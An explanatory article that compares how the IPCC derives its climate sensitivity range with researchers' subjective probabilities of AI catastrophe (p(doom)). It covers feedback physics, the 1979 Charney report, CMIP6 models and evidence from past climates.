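# Climate sensitivity ranges and subjective probabilities of AI catastrophe

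## What the two numbers say

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the long-run rise in the Earth's average surface temperature after the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Climate scientists state it in degrees Celsius, as a range. The informal term p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the probability a person assigns to artificial intelligence causing a catastrophe, expressed as a percentage. Both figures come up in arguments about how much to give up now to avoid harm later.

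The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, last revised its estimate of climate sensitivity in 2021. The *Summary for Policymakers* of that year's assessment (Allan, Arias and colleagues) gives a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% that the true value lies in the range, and "very likely" means at least 90%.

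The AI figures reached a wide audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him on X and, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, reported his figure alongside two older ones. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, had estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

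### Three AI figures for different events

Hubinger's statement was the most exact of the three. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes him as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and giving his own figure as ">10% within the next decade". The event is the death of everyone, and the period runs to about 2036. The figure is a lower bound, so 11% and 60% would both satisfy it. *‘AI could kill all humans’* (Financial Express) points out that Hubinger was giving his personal view, not Anthropic's. He later called the risk from today's models low, and his estimate is about systems that nobody has built yet.

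Hinton has given the same numbers for different outcomes. He said 10 to 20% on BBC Radio 4 in December 2024, and *Ilmuwan Penerima Nobel Beri Peringatan* (Okezone, 2024) reported this as the chance of extinction within three decades. A year later, according to Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns software engineering jobs could shrink sharply in 2026*, he repeated 10 to 20% for AI taking over the world, which some or all people might survive. In September 2026, a BBC interviewer asked him whether he put the risk of AI wiping out humanity, perhaps in as little as ten years, above 10%. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he replied that 10% seemed to him "not an unreasonable estimate", that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, and that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

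The length of the period matters a good deal. If the chance of extinction were 10% in every decade that humanity reached, the chance over three decades would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, which is above the top of Hinton's 2024 range. The constant rate is only an assumption, but his 2024 and 2026 answers are consistent only if he places much of the risk early, has become more worried, or does not mean the figures to be precise enough for this calculation. There is some evidence for the last two readings. He told CNN in December 2025 that he was "probably more worried" than before. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that he has also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". news.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* describes the 10 to 20% as a way of conveying that people should take the possibility seriously, and that humanity will probably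 be fine if it does the right thing.

At a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom), a term he said he hated. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well". He didn't specify an event or a date. Extinction would count as going badly, but so would many lesser disasters. Because the two figures add up to 100%, they assign no probability to an outcome in between.

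People often use p(doom) loosely. Some mean human extinction, according to Axios, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The broader technical term, existential catastrophe, means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. A person can consistently assign 5% to extinction and 25% to existential catastrophe, so p(doom) estimates are hard to compare unless people state the event and the period.

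Retellings soon drop these details. Shendruk quotes Hubinger correctly but then restates his claim as a chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030, which shortens ten years to about four. The summary points above the L.A. Times article have "this decade", while the article has "within the next decade". L'Express' *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité* credits the 10% to Coxon. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but gave no percentage.

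Estimates from other public figures vary much more widely. L'Express cites values from 0.1% to 100%. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, says any estimate is a wild guess and thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which the median probability given for extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%.

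### Climate sensitivity is not a forecast

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled from its pre-industrial level of about 280 parts per million to 560 and stayed there. *How scientists estimate ‘climate sensitivity’* (Hausfather, 2018) explains that the warming would continue for a long time because the extra heat takes decades to spread down through the deep ocean. A sensitivity of 3°C therefore does not mean that the Earth will be 3°C warmer by some particular year.

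The transient climate response is the warming at the time carbon dioxide doubles, after rising 1% a year for about 70 years. It is lower than equilibrium climate sensitivity because the ocean is still warming. Earth system sensitivity also includes the effects of very slow changes, such as those in ice sheets and vegetation.

Warming by a given date depends on emissions as well as climate sensitivity, so Allan and colleagues give a separate range for each of several emissions scenarios. For the years 2081 to 2100, compared with 1850 to 1900, warming is very likely to be 1.0 to 1.8°C if emissions are very low, 2.1 to 3.5°C if they are intermediate and 3.3 to 5.7°C if they are very high. Readers can easily mistake the intermediate range for the sensitivity range because the two are similar.

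The IPCC estimates how the climate would respond to a given path of emissions, but not how likely each path is. Anyone who wants the overall chance of more than 3°C of warming by the end of the century has to supply probabilities for how governments, companies and consumers will behave. A p(doom) normally already includes probabilities for what people will do. Hubinger's 10% has to include his estimates of whether researchers will learn to control very capable systems and whether anyone will slow their development in the meantime.

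### A range for a quantity, a probability for an event

In the IPCC's statement, 2.5 and 4 are temperatures, and the word "likely" gives the probability separately, as at least 66%. The endpoints of Hinton's "10 to 20%" are themselves probabilities, and he attaches no further probability to the interval. If Hubinger's 10% has a counterpart in the climate statement, it is the 66% rather than the best estimate of 3°C.

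A scientist who gives a range for climate sensitivity can also give a probability to a claim that is either true or false, such as "sensitivity is above 5°C", just as Hubinger gives one to extinction. A very likely range of 2 to 5°C leaves at most a 10% chance that sensitivity is below 2°C or above 5°C. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a single scale of likelihood words for both the occurrence of a single event and a climate parameter lying within a range, and the 2021 report kept that scale. On it, anything from 0 to 33% is "unlikely", which would include Hinton's 10 to 20% chance of human extinction, though few people would hear his figure that way. The note cites evidence that readers interpret such words differently depending on how grave the consequences seem.

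The two figures describe different kinds of thing. Climate sensitivity is a property of the planet with a value that nobody knows exactly, and better evidence should narrow the range around that value. A p(doom) is a person's probability for an event, such as extinction within a decade, that will either happen or not. Better evidence should move that probability towards 0 or 100%, and on the ordinary reading of such figures there is no true probability, such as 12%, to discover. Two researchers with different p(doom)s may disagree about how the technology works, or only about how people will respond to it.

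Human action also affects the two figures differently. Cutting emissions changes how much the Earth warms but not climate sensitivity, which is the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. Work on AI safety, or a treaty to slow development, is meant to change the probability of catastrophe. If a high p(doom) frightened governments into effective action, the risk would fall, which could leave the original estimate too high.

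A probability can be stated as the chance that an event will happen or the chance that it won't, and the choice affects how people react. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that people take a 10% chance of dying more negatively than a 90% chance of surviving, and they advise authors to consider stating both. Heute's *Nobelpreisträger schockt* reports that Hinton puts humanity's chances of survival at 80 to 90%, which is equivalent to his usual estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that humanity won't survive.

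### Degrees of belief and counted cases

A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a number from 0 to 1. Hubinger's "more than 10%" (more than 0.1) is an example. An observed frequency is a proportion found by counting. If an airline loses two planes in a million flights, its observed frequency of loss is two in a million. Axios remarks that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The comparison conveys the size of Hubinger's number well enough, but his number is not an observed frequency like an airline's loss rate, because nobody can count civilisations that built superhuman AI.

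When no one has counted how often an event happens, people estimate its probability from the frequency of similar past cases, called a reference class. An insurer, for example, prices a young driver's policy from the accidents of other young drivers. For AI, the choice of class can determine the estimate. The optimists in the L.A. Times article cite nuclear power, the population explosion and the Y2K computer bug. Catastrophe looks rare in this class because people adjusted and the predicted disasters did not come. Hinton instead asks how often a less intelligent thing has controlled a more intelligent one. He can think of only one case, a baby and its mother, so continued human control looks rare. Neither side has an obvious way to show that its class is the right one.

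A prior is the probability distribution a person assumes before considering the evidence at hand. A doctor who knows that one patient in a hundred has a disease starts from 1% before she sees the test result. Strong evidence brings people with different priors closer to agreement. When the evidence is weak, their estimates stay close to their priors, so two careful readers of the same AI research may reach very different probabilities.

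Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Checking this takes many forecasts. If humanity is still here in 2036, someone who gave a 15% chance of AI catastrophe by then and someone who gave a 0.1% chance can both claim that events did not refute them.

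The 66% behind the IPCC's "likely" is also a degree of belief, one that a panel has agreed on. It is not a counted frequency, because there is only one Earth and nobody can double its carbon dioxide repeatedly to count how often the warming falls between 2.5 and 4°C. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow IPCC authors to base a likelihood on statistics, model results or expert views.

### What depends on the answer

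Critics of p(doom) object mainly to its apparent precision. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, treats it as a made-up number that saves people from having to keep a complicated matter in mind. Shendruk complains that the 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal, is by two writers who have spent much of their careers on environmental controversies, including climate change. They say this experience taught them the need to examine the pathways to catastrophe, and the assumptions and mathematics behind claims that only seem precise.

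More charitably, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, according to Axios. IPCC authors are not allowed to use their likelihood scale that way. Under their guidance, they should not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know. Where the processes behind a variable are poorly known, they should describe the evidence and the agreement among experts instead of giving a likelihood.

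People reason with these numbers, whatever they mean by them. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had always worried more about climate change than about AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says that he does not know how worried he ought to be, and asks whether he could look his small grandson in the face if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years and made no great effort to reduce it. He also calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This calculation assumes that a 0.1% change in such a probability is a meaningful amount, as a tenth of a degree is for climate sensitivity. Whether it is meaningful depends on what supports each number, and on whether a difference in that support should change what people do.

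## Theory and simulation: how physics yields a climate range

The climate range is based first on the Earth's energy budget. The Earth absorbs sunlight and radiates heat to space, and its temperature holds steady when the two flows are equal. Extra carbon dioxide traps some of the outgoing heat, so more energy comes in than goes out and the surface warms. A warmer planet radiates more heat, and the warming continues until the flows balance again. The IPCC's *Box 7.1, Figure 1* shows this for a doubling of carbon dioxide, where the imbalance is largest at the start and shrinks to zero as the surface warms.

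### Sensitivity as forcing divided by feedback

How far the temperature has to rise depends on two quantities. Radiative forcing, F, is the change in the Earth's energy balance that a disturbance such as added carbon dioxide causes, in watts per square metre (W/m²). The feedback parameter, λ, is the extra energy the Earth sheds to space for each degree of warming. After T degrees of warming, the remaining imbalance N is

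N = F − λT

At equilibrium N is zero, so T = F / λ. When F is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, T is the equilibrium climate sensitivity. A smaller feedback parameter λ means a higher sensitivity, because a planet that loses less extra energy per degree of warming must warm more to restore the balance.

The IPCC chapter *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo et al., 2021) estimates the forcing from a doubling of CO₂ at 3.93 ± 0.47 W/m². The feedback parameter has a minus sign there because it represents energy leaving the planet. The figures below omit the sign, which does not affect the arithmetic.

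If warming raised the temperature by the same amount everywhere and changed nothing else, basic radiation physics would give the feedback parameter. A warm body radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature (σT⁴, where σ is a known constant and T is now the temperature itself), so each extra degree adds 4σT³. At the Earth's average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C), that is about 5.4 W/m². The greenhouse effect keeps about 40% of the surface's heat from escaping, which leaves between 3.2 and 3.3 W/m². Forster and colleagues settled on 3.22 after more detailed calculations. Doubling carbon dioxide would therefore warm the Earth by about 1.2°C (3.93 / 3.22) if nothing else responded.

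Other parts of the climate also respond to warming, and the responses that alter the flow of energy again are called feedbacks. An amplifying feedback reduces the extra energy the Earth sheds per degree of warming, so it lowers the feedback parameter.

Water vapour feedback amplifies warming the most. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a strong greenhouse gas, and satellite records show the atmosphere growing moister. A smaller effect partly offsets this feedback, because the upper air in the tropics warms faster than the surface and easily radiates heat to space. Forster and colleagues combine the two effects because they depend on each other. Melting snow and sea ice also amplify warming by exposing darker land and water, which absorb more sunlight.

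Subtracting the central estimates from 3.22 one after another builds up the sensitivity:

| Process added | Amount taken off λ, in W/m² per °C (very likely range) | λ so far | Sensitivity so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature alone | – | 3.22 | 1.2°C |
| Water vapour and upper-air warming | 1.30 (1.1 to 1.5) | 1.92 | 2.0°C |
| Snow and ice | 0.35 (0.10 to 0.60) | 1.57 | 2.5°C |
| Clouds | 0.42 (−0.10 to 0.94) | 1.15 | 3.4°C |
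| Vegetation and air chemistry | −0.01 (−0.27 to 0.25) | 1.16 | 3.4°C |

The result, 3.93 / 1.16 = 3.4°C, is a little above the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C, which corresponds to a feedback parameter of 1.3. The IPCC's estimate also draws on evidence from past climates and recent warming.

The warming a feedback adds depends on which other feedbacks are already operating. In the table, clouds add 0.9°C because water vapour and ice have already halved the feedback parameter. Acting alone, the same cloud feedback would add about 0.2°C.

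### Why clouds dominate the uncertainty

Clouds cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping heat from below. On balance, low clouds mostly cool it, while thin high ones tend to warm it. A warmer climate can change how much cloud there is, how high it sits and whether it consists of ice or water. The total effect is the sum of the resulting warming and cooling, with many of the contributions similar in size.

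Forster and colleagues therefore estimated the feedback separately for seven kinds of cloud response and added the results. High clouds rise as the climate warms, but their tops stay at about the same temperature, so they send no more heat to space than before even though the surface below is warmer. This amplifies the warming, with a feedback of 0.22 W/m² per degree. Low clouds over the subtropical oceans contribute another 0.20. Warmer seas cause more dry air from above to mix into these clouds, which thins them, so they reflect less sunlight.

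The largest remaining uncertainty is about the sheets of cloud that spread out from the tops of tropical storms. They seem to shrink with warming, which lets more heat escape but also lets in more sunlight. Forster and colleagues put the net effect at −0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and have low confidence even in its sign. Models simulate these clouds poorly, so the estimate relies mainly on satellite measurements of how the clouds vary from year to year.

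The total cloud feedback is very likely between −0.10 and 0.94, a range more than twice as wide as that for water vapour. Clouds account for more than half of the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the overall feedback parameter, even though their range is about half as wide as in the IPCC's previous assessment. Forster and colleagues now consider it very unlikely that clouds reduce warming overall.

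To combine the feedbacks, the researchers assumed that errors in different feedbacks were independent. In climate models, some feedbacks partly offset each other, so treating them as independent overstates the models' spread by 17%. The researchers kept the simpler assumption because they did not understand the links between feedbacks well enough to quantify them.

### The long upper tail

Sensitivity is inversely proportional to the feedback parameter, so lowering the parameter changes sensitivity more than raising it by the same amount. If the true parameter is 0.4 above the estimate of 1.16, sensitivity is 2.5°C, which is 0.9°C lower than estimated. If it is 0.4 below, sensitivity is 5.2°C, which is 1.8°C higher. At the ends of the very likely range for the feedback parameter, 1.81 and 0.51, the formula gives 2.2 and 7.7°C.

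In 2007 the geophysicists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker argued that this lopsided shape is inevitable. If errors in the feedback estimates follow a symmetrical bell curve, the distribution for sensitivity has a long upper tail. They also argued that learning more about the individual processes would do little to reduce the chance of very large warming. The economist Martin Weitzman later made such tails central to the economics of climate policy.

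The 2021 numbers only partly support Roe and Baker's second claim. If the feedback parameter follows a bell curve centred on 1.16 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the forcing is fixed at 3.93, the chance that sensitivity exceeds 5°C is about 17%. Research that cut the standard deviation by a quarter would still leave a chance of 11%. Halving the standard deviation would reduce the chance to 3%, so a large enough gain in knowledge would remove most of the tail.

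In 2010, Ilya Zaliapin and Michael Ghil replied that Roe and Baker's argument applies a linear approximation beyond the range where it holds. T = F / λ treats the feedback parameter as a constant, so it gives unlimited warming as λ approaches zero. In a real climate, the feedbacks change as the planet warms, and when λ is near zero those changes determine how much it warms. The objection is sound as far as infinite warming goes, but it does not show that the tail is thin. Forster and colleagues conclude with high confidence that the feedback parameter shrinks as the Earth gets warmer, mainly because the water vapour and cloud feedbacks strengthen. That makes high outcomes somewhat more likely, but estimates of the effect vary too much for them to quantify it.

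### Five simulations and a range

Calculating the feedbacks by hand requires their strengths as inputs. A general circulation model simulates air, heat and moisture on a three-dimensional grid covering the globe, and many of those strengths emerge from its equations for smaller processes. In 1979, at the White House's request, the US National Academy of Sciences asked nine scientists to assess the results of such models. They met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, under the meteorologist Jule Charney.

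In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues first divided a forcing of about 4 W/m², which they trusted to within 25%, by a feedback parameter of about 4 for temperature alone, and got 1°C of warming. Including water vapour roughly halved the feedback parameter and doubled the warming to 2°C. After adding snow, ice and the uncertainty about clouds, they put the parameter at 1.7 ± 0.8. This gave a range of 1.6 to 4.5°C, with a likely value of 2.4°C, much closer to the bottom of the range than to the top.

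The 1979 Charney report based its main conclusion on five runs of general circulation models, three from Syukuro Manabe's group at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton and two from James Hansen's group at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies.

| Run | Geography and seasons | Clouds respond to warming? | Warming for doubled carbon dioxide | Form in which the panel had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
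| Manabe 1 | Simplified sector of one hemisphere, no seasons | No | About 3°C | Published paper |
| Manabe 2 | Simplified sector of one hemisphere, no seasons | Yes | About 3°C | Unpublished manuscript |
| Manabe 3 | Realistic globe, seasons | No | About 2°C | Personal communication |
| Hansen 1 | Realistic globe, seasons | Yes | 3.5°C | Research proposal |
| Hansen 2 | Realistic globe, no seasons | Yes | 3.9°C | Personal communication |

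Manabe's first two figures are averages for a hemisphere. His third comes from a run with four times the carbon dioxide, and the panel halved the result because doubling had produced about half as much warming as quadrupling in his second run. The panel noted that halving might not be accurate, since quadrupling melted all the Arctic ice in summer. The two groups had built their models independently, but neither model let ocean currents carry heat. The panel set aside results from the British Meteorological Office because that model fixed the sea surface temperature in advance.

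In *Charney's Puzzle*, Hansen (2024) explains why his group's model warmed by about 4°C, twice as much as Manabe's global run. Water vapour and ice raised the warming from 1.2 to 2.4°C in Hansen's model and from 1.2 to 2.0°C in Manabe's. Manabe held clouds fixed, but in Hansen's model cloud cover fell slightly, which accounted for the rest of the warming. On Hansen's figures, clouds reduced the feedback parameter by about 0.7 W/m² per degree, which is still within the IPCC's 2021 very likely range for cloud feedback.

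His group took three years to work this out in full. Researchers who disagreed about the total could identify the process responsible and study it. Two people with different p(doom)s can do the same only if they set out the steps behind their figures.

Charney's panel lacked Hansen's full analysis, but it had a good idea of where each model went wrong. Air rising in Hansen's simulated storm clouds did not mix with the drier air around it, so the clouds grew too tall and carried too much moisture upwards. Manabe's method carried too little moisture upwards. When Hansen's group tried a version of it in one of their own models, much less vapour and cloud reached high levels. Snow and ice also reached too far towards the equator in Hansen's first run and not far enough in Manabe's first two. The panel concluded that Hansen's runs probably overstated the amplifying feedbacks and Manabe's understated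 them.

They set out the step from this judgement to a range in one paragraph near the end of their chapter on models. Manabe's lowest result, 2°C, became the lower bound. For the upper bound they took 3.5°C from Hansen's first run, which they considered more realistic than the one that gave 3.9°C. They then widened the range at both ends. They had found no evidence that low or middle clouds would strongly counteract the warming, so they allowed only 0.5°C for error on the low side. High clouds were more uncertain, and for these they allowed 1°C on the high side:

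- 2 − 0.5 = 1.5°C
- 3.5 + 1 = 4.5°C

They put the most probable value "near 3°C", the midpoint of the widened range, without calculating it separately. Their report's summary gives the result as near 3°C "with a probable error of ±1.5°C".

Half the width of the range therefore comes from margins that the panel chose. Charney and colleagues acknowledged this, describing their use of the two sets of runs as bounds as "at best informed guesses". Every model gave at least 2°C, so the physics made negligible warming very hard to defend, but it did not require an upper margin of 1°C rather than 2°C.

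They also did not attach a percentage to the range. In statistics, a probable error traditionally marks an interval with an even chance of containing the true value. Hansen recalls Charney later explaining that the range had at least a 50% chance of being right. The IPCC uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, so two ranges with the same endpoints can represent different levels of confidence.

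The simpler models served as a check. Their range of 1.6 to 4.5°C almost matched the panel's, although their likely value was 0.6°C lower. This agreement was stronger evidence for the size of the warming than for the width of the range, because both kinds of model used much the same physics for carbon dioxide and water vapour, and neither represented clouds reliably. The panel called clouds one of the weakest links in the models. Individual clouds are smaller than the boxes of a model's grid, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas. They can adjust these formulas until the model reproduces today's clouds, but Charney and colleagues warned that this does not guarantee that the model's clouds will respond correctly to more carbon dioxide.

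### Why the IPCC did not use the spread of the newest models

For its 2021 assessment, the IPCC had results from dozens of models in the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6). Modelling groups around the world run the same experiments for the project so that researchers can compare the results. To find a model's sensitivity, researchers usually quadruple its carbon dioxide abruptly and simulate the next 150 years. They plot the energy imbalance against the warming as the climate adjusts, then fit a straight line. The slope of the line gives the feedback parameter, and extending the line to zero imbalance gives the eventual warming, which they halve to estimate the effect of a doubling.

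According to Hausfather, about 35% of the new models had a sensitivity above 4.5°C, and 18% had one above 5°C. Sensitivities in the previous generation ranged from 2.1 to 4.7°C and averaged 3.1°C.

The main cause was again clouds, whose amplifying effect was about 20% larger on average than in the older models. Part of the increase came from more realistic clouds over the Southern Ocean, many of which contain both ice crystals and water droplets that stay liquid below freezing. Warming replaces the ice with droplets, which are smaller and far more numerous, so the clouds become brighter and reflect more sunlight. The older models started with too little liquid in these clouds, so warming could turn too much ice into water. This exaggerated the brightening and held down the models' sensitivity. Several groups corrected the error to match satellite observations, and Forster and colleagues have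 medium confidence that changes of this kind explain the higher sensitivity of some models.

Correcting one error in a model can therefore make its total less accurate, if that error had been offsetting another. Forster and colleagues report that the models still shared errors in their subtropical low clouds and in the high clouds that spread from tropical storms.

The strongest reason for not adopting the models' spread was that some models did poorly at reproducing climates that scientists can check. Some high-sensitivity models matched recent warming and evidence of ancient climates less well than models within the IPCC's very likely range. Some of the least sensitive models also fitted the ancient climates poorly.

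The spread was also unsuitable as a probability distribution. The 35% above 4.5°C is a share of the models that research groups happened to build, and some of those models share components. Three versions of one cloud scheme would count three times without being independent evidence. Forster and colleagues add that there are too few models to cover all the ways models could be wrong. Treating each model as one draw from the possible climates would give an 18% chance of a sensitivity above 5°C, while the IPCC's very likely range implies only about 5%.

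In earlier assessments, the IPCC used the models' sensitivities directly as evidence. In 2021 it did not, although it still relied on models to estimate forcing and individual feedbacks, and to interpret observations. It also kept the most sensitive models as a guide to unlikely outcomes with severe effects, because it had only medium confidence in its upper limit of 5°C and could not exclude higher values. Feedback calculations alone would have allowed values up to 7.7°C, so the 5°C limit depends on evidence from measurements of recent warming and traces of ancient climates.

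## Observations: how the climate range was tested and revised

Researchers can also estimate climate sensitivity without knowing the strength of any single feedback. People have been adding greenhouse gases to the air since at least the late 19th century, and thermometers have recorded the resulting warming. Researchers can calculate the overall feedback parameter from that warming, an estimate of the forcing over the same period, and the remaining energy imbalance.

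### Warming since the 19th century

*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) compared 1861 to 1880 with 2006 to 2018. The surface warmed by 1.03°C. The energy imbalance, which scientists measure mainly as heat building up in the ocean, grew by about 0.6 W/m², and the forcing grew by an estimated 1.83 W/m². The warming had therefore increased the heat Earth loses to space by about 1.2 W/m² (1.83 − 0.6). At that rate, a forcing of 4.0 W/m² from doubled carbon dioxide gives a sensitivity of about 3.3°C.

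Allowing for the uncertainty in each input gives a 5 to 95% range of 1.9 to 14.4°C. The range is wide mainly because of aerosols, fine airborne particles that cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. The aerosols people have added since the 19th century may offset between 0.37 and 3.15 W/m² of the greenhouse forcing. A large offset would mean that the net forcing was small, so the planet would have to be very sensitive to have warmed by a degree. If aerosols offset almost nothing, sensitivity could be as low as 1.2°C.

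Earlier studies using this method often gave low values. In 2018 the independent researcher Nicholas Lewis and the climatologist Judith Curry used a warming of 0.8°C, a forcing of 2.5 W/m² and an imbalance of 0.5 W/m², which gives a sensitivity of 1.5°C (3.8 × 0.8 / 2.0). Their forcing was higher than the later estimate, so the same formula gave a lower sensitivity. When Sherwood and colleagues repeated their calculation with the weaker aerosol cooling that the IPCC had assumed in 2013, the median fell from 3.1 to 2.5°C and the top of the range from 14.4 to about 5°C.

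Their aerosol range may include cooling that is too strong. Greenhouse gases and aerosols have warmed and cooled different regions at different times. Studies that use those differences to separate the two effects give lower and narrower ranges, such as 1.3 to 3.1°C. The team kept the simpler calculation because it needed fewer assumptions.

The energy-budget method also gave low values because the ocean has warmed unevenly. In the western tropical Pacific, warm air rises and heats the upper atmosphere across the tropics. More heat then escapes to space, and the air becomes more stable, which favours low clouds that reflect sunlight. Warming in the eastern Pacific stays near the surface and thins the low clouds there. Since the 19th century the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean have warmed little, so clouds have held back some of the warming. Climate scientists call this the pattern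 effect. If these regions later warm as much as the rest, clouds will no longer hold back warming, and a sensitivity calculated from past warming will be too low.

When researchers ran six atmospheric models with observed sea temperatures and sea ice, the simulated energy flows implied a sensitivity of 1.6 to 2.1°C. The same models gave 2.4 to 4.6°C when their carbon dioxide quadrupled and the ocean warmed in the pattern the models predict. Correcting for this difference raised the sensitivity that best fits the historical record from 2.5°C to 3.8°C. It also removed any useful upper limit, since even 20°C was no longer clearly inconsistent with the observations.

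The correction depends on the uneven warming being temporary. Chemical traces of past climates suggest that the eastern Pacific and the far south eventually warm more, and cold water rising from the deep ocean explains the delay. But the models don't reproduce the pattern seen since about 1980. If carbon dioxide is causing part of that pattern, sensitivity is closer to the uncorrected figure.

Neither complication weakens the case against very low values. The Earth has warmed by about 1°C under a smaller forcing than a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, and it is still gaining heat, which is very hard to reconcile with a sensitivity of 1.5°C or less.

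### The last ice age and the upper limit

About 20,000 years ago, at the coldest point of the last ice age, the Earth was 3 to 7°C colder than just before industrialisation. Bubbles in ice cores preserve carbon dioxide and methane from that time. The cold lasted for thousands of years, long enough for the ocean to adjust, so researchers don't have to correct for a large energy imbalance. They count the ice sheets as part of the forcing because the definition of climate sensitivity excludes such slow changes.

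For a fixed forcing, cooling is proportional to sensitivity. Sherwood and colleagues found that a sensitivity of about 2.5°C best fits the ice age. If that value corresponds to 5°C of cooling, the middle of the range, a sensitivity of 4.5°C would have produced 9°C of cooling, well beyond the coldest reconstruction. Warming since the 19th century does not rule out a high sensitivity, because strong aerosol cooling or a large pattern effect could have hidden it.

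A high value could still be right if the ice sheets and dust of the period cooled the Earth much less than researchers think. To get 6°C, researchers would have to assume that the coldest reconstruction is right and that the ice sheets had less than half the effect found in most studies. Alternatively, feedbacks may amplify temperature changes less in a cold climate than in today's, which would fit Forster and colleagues' conclusion that the feedback parameter shrinks with warming.

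A warm period in the Pliocene epoch, about 3 million years ago, provides a partial check on estimates of climate sensitivity. The Earth was then 1 to 5°C warmer than before industrialisation, and the best-fitting sensitivity is 3.2°C. This estimate is uncertain mainly because greenhouse gas levels are poorly known. No ice core is old enough to record the carbon dioxide, so scientists infer it from indirect chemical evidence. For the cold period, the main uncertainty is the ice sheets. Because the likely errors differ, the two periods together give a tighter range than either alone, roughly 1.5 to 5°C.

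### How the 2020 assessment combined the evidence

Sherwood and 24 colleagues combined evidence from recent warming and past climates with process evidence (estimates of individual feedbacks from satellites, detailed models and theory). They used effective sensitivity, which is calculated from the standard 150-year model experiment and is usually a little below equilibrium sensitivity.

The team used Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given evidence. For each possible sensitivity, they calculated how probable each line of evidence would be if that value were true, multiplied these probabilities together and then multiplied the result by a prior. They then rescaled the products to add up to 1, which gave a probability distribution.

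Multiplying how well a value fits each line of evidence narrows the range. If a sensitivity of 6°C fits each of three lines 30% as well as the best value does, it fits all three together only about 3% as well (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). A value that one line firmly excludes remains excluded even if another line is consistent with it.

The baseline result has a median of 3.1°C, a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C and a 5 to 95% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. The 66% range for equilibrium sensitivity is slightly higher, at 2.6 to 4.1°C. Recent warming was the strongest evidence against low values, and the ice age was the strongest evidence against high ones.

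Multiplying the numbers is valid only if the lines of evidence are largely independent. If the same mistake affected all three, the 6°C in the example would still fit about 30% as well as the best value. Climate models could introduce such a shared error, because the researchers used them to interpret every line. Modellers also know how much the Earth has warmed and may have discarded model versions that didn't match that warming. The team replied that each line used different aspects of the models, and that they had checked the main feedbacks against observations unrelated to the warming record.

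They also looked for specific errors that could affect two lines at once. Several would partly cancel, pushing one estimate up and another down. The exception was the pattern effect. If carbon dioxide causes more of the uneven warming than models predict, the estimates from feedbacks and from recent warming are both too high. Allowing for this shared error widened the 90% range from those two lines from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C, which is a small change. A shared error that nobody has thought of would not show up in such a test, so the team also tried removing whole lines of evidence:

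| Calculation | Median, °C | 66% range, °C | 5 to 95% range, °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.1 | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without recent warming | 2.9 | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without the ice age | 3.2 | 2.6–4.1 | 2.3–5.1 |
| Without the past warm climate | 3.1 | 2.5–4.0 | 2.2–5.1 |
| Without any past climates | 3.3 | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
| Without process evidence | 3.1 | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| More room for surprises in each line | 3.1 | 2.5–4.0 | 2.2–4.9 |
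| Different prior | 3.5 | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |
| Different prior, without process evidence | 3.7 | 2.8–5.2 | 2.3–6.9 |

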